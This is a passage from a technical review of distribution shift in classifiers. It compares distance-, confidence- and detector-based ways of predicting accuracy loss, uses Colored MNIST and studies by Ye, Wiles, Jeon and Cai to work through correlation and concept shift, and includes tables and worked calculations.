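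Xie and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution because, even among corruptions, neither average confidence nor Fréchet distance was consistently the better predictor. Average confidence did better on both CIFAR benchmarks, but Fréchet distance did better on TinyImageNet-C, with an R² of 0.727.

### Why a fit on one family fails on another

A single line can predict accuracy from distance only if a given distance always lowers accuracy by the same amount. Different families of shifts move the features in different directions, so the line's slope changes with the family. The table compares three shifts of the two classes in the plane, all with the same Fréchet distance. Its dispersion values are averages per point, before taking the logarithm.

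| Test data | Fréchet distance | Dispersion | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 4.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Every point moves right by 1.74 | 1.74 | 3.0 | 94% | 80.2% |
| Every point moves up by 1.74 | 1.74 | 4.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Class mix changes from 50/50 to 90/10 | 1.74 | 1.5 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A line fitted on rightward moves would be nearly right for other rightward moves. But it would predict a loss of about 17 points for both the upward move and the new class mix, and neither lowers accuracy.

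Dispersion handles the upward move correctly but not the change in class mix. Neither class has moved, but the average separation falls because the rare class, though now far from the centre of all the points, has so few members. Xie and colleagues tested imbalanced versions of the corrupted CIFAR sets, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, and their score still reached an average R² of 0.953 on CIFAR-10-C. When the groups weren't weighted by size, the R² for a ResNet-50 fell from 0.968 to 0.748. But R² only measures how well a line fits across corruptions that share the same imbalance. It doesn't show that a line fitted on balanced sets would work on imbalanced ones, and the calculation above suggests that it might not.

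Average confidence correctly predicts the effect of both harmless shifts in this example. For the harmful shift, it falls by about 4 points while accuracy falls by more than 17, so it correctly indicates a loss but badly understates it. This is why Guillory and colleagues got better results on natural photographs by fitting a line than by using the difference of confidences directly. The fitted slope compensates for the understatement, as long as the understatement is similar for new shifts.

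Confidence can predict the accuracy drop where distance fails because it depends on where the points lie relative to the class boundary. But a fall in confidence is partly an effect of the shift on the classifier, which makes it closer to an early sign of harm than to a measure of how much the data changed. Its success is therefore limited as evidence about magnitude.

### Noticing a shift and noticing harm

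Many monitoring systems only check whether the data have changed, but how easily a change is detected can be almost unrelated to whether it does harm. In the plane, suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the average of the new points differs from the old average by four standard errors. An upward move of 1, which is harmless, needs about 16 points to trigger it. A rightward move of 1, which lowers accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, needs about 80 because the two classes already spread the data out horizontally.

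Nguyen and colleagues designed their retraining detector, CALD, to respond to drops in accuracy instead. CALD trains the network to contradict its own answers on a batch while still classifying labelled baseline examples correctly. On a familiar batch, the network is confident in its answers, so these two goals conflict and the error on the labelled examples stays high. If the network is unsure, it has less to unlearn and that error falls. CALD repeats this on many baseline batches to find the usual range of error, then raises an alarm if a new batch gives an unusually low one.

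If the alarm threshold is the lowest 5% of 99 baseline runs, the chance of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most 6%. This guarantee holds only if the settings are fixed in advance. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each case in their main comparison using data known to be shifted. The guarantee therefore does not cover those results, which may also be somewhat optimistic.

In reported tests with two tabular networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets at four levels of severity, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts. It also had the best overall balance on benign shifts, where an alarm is a mistake. Its signal grew with the harm a shift did, not with the shift's magnitude. This finding is experimental, not proven. The accompanying theorem covers only very large shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets where it was checked. The mechanism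 behind the theorem did hold on nine of the ten, where contradicting the network's answers interfered less with the labelled examples when the batch was shifted.

The results partly agree with those of Guillory and colleagues, whose method also measures how sure the network is of its answers. Both methods could mistake a harmless shift for a harmful one, because a network may become less sure on unfamiliar data even where its answers are still right.

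## What if the link between inputs and labels changes?

Some shifts change a pattern that a classifier relies on. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. More than 90% of the blond people in the training photographs were women, and more than 90% of the others were men. In the test photographs, hair colour and gender were unrelated, so a network that had learned to answer "blond" for every woman would be right about only half of the women.

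Gender is spuriously correlated with the label here, meaning the two go together in the training data but not in the test data. Neither noise nor class imbalance is this kind of shift. A shift like this can reduce accuracy to well below chance while barely changing common distance measures.

### Red and green digits

In Colored MNIST, the standard example, MNIST's handwritten digits are red or green. Colour correlates with the label in the training data, and this correlation is reversed in the test data.

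Suppose images of the digits 0 to 4 are labelled "low" and images of 5 to 9 are labelled "high". The two labels are equally common, but a random quarter of all labels are wrong. In the training data, 90% of the images labelled "low" are red and 90% of those labelled "high" are green. In the test data, both figures are 10%.

| Image | Share of training images | Share of test images | Chance of the label "low" in training | Chance of the label "low" in testing |
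|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, low digit | 35% | 15% | 96% | 25% |
| Green, low digit | 15% | 35% | 25% | 96% |
| Red, high digit | 15% | 35% | 75% | 4% |
| Green, high digit | 35% | 15% | 4% | 75% |

The best classifier for the training data predicts "low" for red and "high" for green, whatever the digit. It is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. A classifier that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in both, but training does not favour it because its training accuracy is lower.

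Half the images are red and half show low digits in both the training and test sets, so checking colours and shapes separately would not reveal a change in p(x). Only how often each colour appears with each shape changes, which gives a KL divergence of 0.34 nats between the input distributions. The KL divergence between the joint distributions is 1.76 nats, so most of the shift is in p(y|x). The label distribution p(y) does not change, so its KL divergence is zero. The total variation distance between the joint distributions is 0.8, and the colour classifier loses 80 percentage points of accuracy, the largest drop possible at that distance.

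The reversal is a concept shift only because some labels are wrong. If every label were right, the digit would determine the label in both sets and p(y|x) would stay the same. The reversal would then be a covariate shift, with a TV of 0.8 between the two input distributions, and the colour classifier would still fall from 90% to 10%.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by looking at features instead of whole images. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as colour or background. They assume equal class proportions in the two datasets, reweighting the examples if necessary, and divide the values of z into a set S that occurs in only one dataset and a set T that occurs in both. They then define

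diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift adds up the probability of features that appear in only one dataset, such as pencil strokes when a network trains on photographs and is tested on sketches. Correlation shift adds up how much the label probabilities differ between the datasets for the features they share, with more weight on features that are frequent in both. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

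In the example, both colours have probability ½ in both datasets, so the diversity shift for colour is 0. Each colour's two label probabilities change by 0.8 each, a total of 1.6, so the correlation shift is ½ · (½ · 1.6 + ½ · 1.6) = 0.8.

The two numbers don't add up to the size of the whole shift. For example, if blurry photographs become more common and nothing else changes, both numbers are zero, but a classifier that does badly on blurry photographs will lose accuracy.

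Ye and colleagues estimate them for real images by training a network to identify which dataset an example came from, fitting smooth densities to the network's features, and computing the integrals by random sampling. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | What differs between training and testing | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photographs, art, cartoons or sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
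| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that prepared the tissue slides | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between background and label | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that classifiers get wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNetV2 | A repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure | 0.01 | 0.49 |

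These estimates are rough. The one for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error bar of 0.80. The estimates are also a poor guide to lost accuracy. ImageNet classifiers lose much more accuracy on ImageNet-A than on ImageNetV2, yet ImageNetV2 has by far the larger estimated shift. Ye and colleagues warn that neither number indicates how difficult a dataset is.

The method works well on Colored MNIST. The next table shows the results when the training colours were kept fixed and the test colours were changed. The first column gives the experiment's setting, interpreted here as the share of images whose colour is the rarer one for their label in training. The last column gives the result of applying the correlation formula to colour and digit together in the example above, where 25% of the labels are wrong.

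| Share with the rarer colour in testing | Wasserstein distance | MMD | Estimated correlation shift | Calculated correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (reversed) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 (as in training) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Completely reversing the colours raised the Wasserstein distance by only 0.02 and MMD by 0.01. Someone monitoring either distance would probably conclude that nothing had changed. Making the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, raised MMD to 1.00.

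### Do training methods help with only one kind?

Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for shifted data on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above the error bar of ordinary training, and lost a point where it was below.

Three methods had a positive total on the diversity datasets but a negative total on the correlation datasets. Two others, VREx and GroupDRO, showed the opposite pattern. No method had a positive total on both, so Ye and colleagues recommend testing on both kinds of dataset.

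The recommendation is sensible, but the scores are weak evidence of a trade-off. On PACS, the error bar for ordinary training rounds to zero, so a method that reduces the MMD between training environments gained a point for being 0.2 percentage points more accurate. On Terra Incognita, it was 4.3 percentage points less accurate but lost only one point. It scored +2 on the diversity datasets, although its average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's (69.7% against 70.5%). The positive scores of VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST. Over all 16 methods, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1, so a method's score on one kind of shift barely predicts its score on the other.

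The methods did differ widely on Colored MNIST. Ordinary training scored 29.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while VREx reached 56.3% and IRM, another method, reached 60.2%. Both fall short of the 75% that a classifier using only the digit would get in the example. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on data like the test set, which nobody could do before deployment.

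### Missing and mismatched attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, created their shifts by choosing which images to train on. Each of their six datasets has a label and a second attribute, such as an object's shape and its colour. In the test images, the values of both attributes are uniformly distributed and unrelated. The training images differ from this in one of three ways:

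- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute goes with the label, except in N images where the two are unrelated.
- **Low-data drift:** some values of the attribute appear in only N images.
- **Unseen data shift:** those values do not appear at all.

They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. A learned augmentation that repaints images with a different attribute value helped most against spurious correlation, and pretraining on ImageNet helped most against low-data drift. Pretraining was also among the best methods for unseen data, but mostly on the simpler, artificial datasets. For unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, image augmentation or a method called DANN did better. Randomly changing the colours of training images was essential on two datasets of simple objects but harmful on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, where colour presumably carries information about the cells.

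One of their smaller experiments comes close to a matched comparison. The dSprites dataset contains three shapes in three colours. When the methods had to name the shape and one colour was missing from training, they made mistakes on the full test set. When they had to name the colour and some shapes were missing, every method was almost perfect. If they left out one shape, training covered six of the nine combinations in both cases, and the TV between training and test data was 0.33. Both are unseen data shifts, so neither type nor size would explain the difference. A likely explanation is that a network can name a colour without using the shape, but learns to use colour when naming shapes.

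The three shifts differ in size. With a small N, spurious correlation in dSprites leaves little more than three of the nine combinations, which gives a TV of nearly 0.67. That is twice the TV of the unseen data shift, so if spurious correlation lowers accuracy more in dSprites, its size may be the reason.

### Several shifts at once

Distribution shifts often occur together in practice. For example, wildlife cameras in new places photograph new backgrounds and a different mix of animals. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues had studied separately. In five datasets, they applied each shift alone to three attributes. They also tested each combination of shifts in six ways, with each shift applied to a different attribute. This gave 33 cases per dataset, and three collections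 of real images brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test sets. They evaluated 26 methods and over 100,000 models.

Combined shifts usually reduced accuracy more than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, adding an easier one usually made little difference. In dSprites, for example, tying colour to shape gives a TV of 0.67, and also leaving out one of three background colours raises it to 0.78. The second shift has little effect on accuracy because the shape's colour already causes the network to misclassify many of the images with the new background. The same may not hold for networks that adapt during testing.

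Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with the others, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues' findings. The results may differ because the studies tested different methods. Simple image augmentations, which could plausibly help against many shifts, did best overall in the 2025 study, while Ye and colleagues mostly compared specialised methods that hardly differed from ordinary training. Vision-language models, which need no training on the task, handled shifts on simple datasets but did much worse on complex real images. The most capable one tested was GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

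### Splitting a drop into parts

After a real shift, one would like to know how much of the lost accuracy is due to new inputs and how much to a change in p(y|x). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for this. The difficulty is that the two p(y|x) can only be compared on inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore define a shared distribution that concentrates on such inputs:

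s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The method has four steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs.
2. Weight each training example by the probability that it came from the test data, and each test example by the probability that it came from the training data. (The weights need adjusting if the datasets differ in size.) Both sets of inputs now follow s(x).
3. Compute the original classifier's error rate on the training data, the weighted training data, the weighted test data and the test data.
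4. Take the difference between each error rate and the next.

For the colour classifier in the Colored MNIST example, the four error rates are 10%, 14.3%, 85.7% and 90%. The first increase, 4.3 points, comes from hard inputs becoming more common. The second, 71.4 points, comes from the change in p(y|x), because both error rates are measured on the same input distribution. The last 4.3 points come from test inputs that were rare in training. The change in p(y|x) therefore accounts for 89% of the 80-point drop in accuracy.

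If all the labels were correct, the error rates would be 10%, 50%, 50% and 90%. The drop would still be 80 points, but none of it would be due to a change in p(y|x).

Cai and colleagues applied the method to predicting employment from US census data and classifying land use from satellite images. The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost to each part, with standard errors of about one point or less.

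| Training and test data | Hard inputs more common | Change in p(y\|x) | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: West Virginia, then Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Census: people up to 25, then all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Census: mostly people up to 25, then all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images: ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images: DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

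In the first row, the change in p(y|x) accounts for three quarters of the drop. Cai and colleagues created this change by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model that included education scored 70% in Maryland, up from 61%.

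The age experiments show how the split can help to choose a remedy. Reweighting the older people in the training data raised accuracy on the whole population from 69% to 80%. This was impossible when the training data contained no older people, so the model needed new data.

The satellite rows show that the split depends on the network as well as the data. The change was the same for both networks, from images taken before 2013 to images from 2016 onwards. Cai and colleagues applied the split to each network's features instead of the pixels. DANN trains a network so that its features look alike in the two datasets, and this reduced the loss from changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the same feature values now went with different labels, which lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, and DANN was no more accurate on the new images than ordinary training. The same change in the data would therefore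 be classed as a change in the inputs for the first network, but mostly as a concept shift for DANN.

The method also depends heavily on overlap between the two sets of inputs. In the second census row, training included nobody over 25, so there was no training p(y|x) for older people to compare with. Any change in p(y|x) for them would count towards the last column, and the −0.01 covers only younger people. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the split is invalid. This would often happen with pixels, because a good classifier can tell clean photographs from noisy ones almost every time.

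### Equal size, different harm

None of these four studies holds the total divergence fixed while changing the type of shift. Ye and colleagues measure two kinds of shift but don't match their sizes. Wiles and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues create shifts by choosing which images to include, so the divergence varies from shift to shift. Cai and colleagues divide up the drop in performance rather than the size of the shift, so a change in p(y|x) may account for most of a drop only because it was the larger change.

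The Colored MNIST example does allow us, in theory, to compare two shifts of the same size. Each has a KL divergence of 0.293 nats, which matches the largest label shift that Khorasani and colleagues tested. The first changes the class mix from 50/50 to 86/14, and the colour classifier stays at 90% accuracy because it is equally accurate on both classes. The second reduces the share of images with the usual colour for their label from 90% to 61%, and the colour classifier's accuracy falls by 29 points. A classifier that uses only the digit stays at 75% under both shifts.
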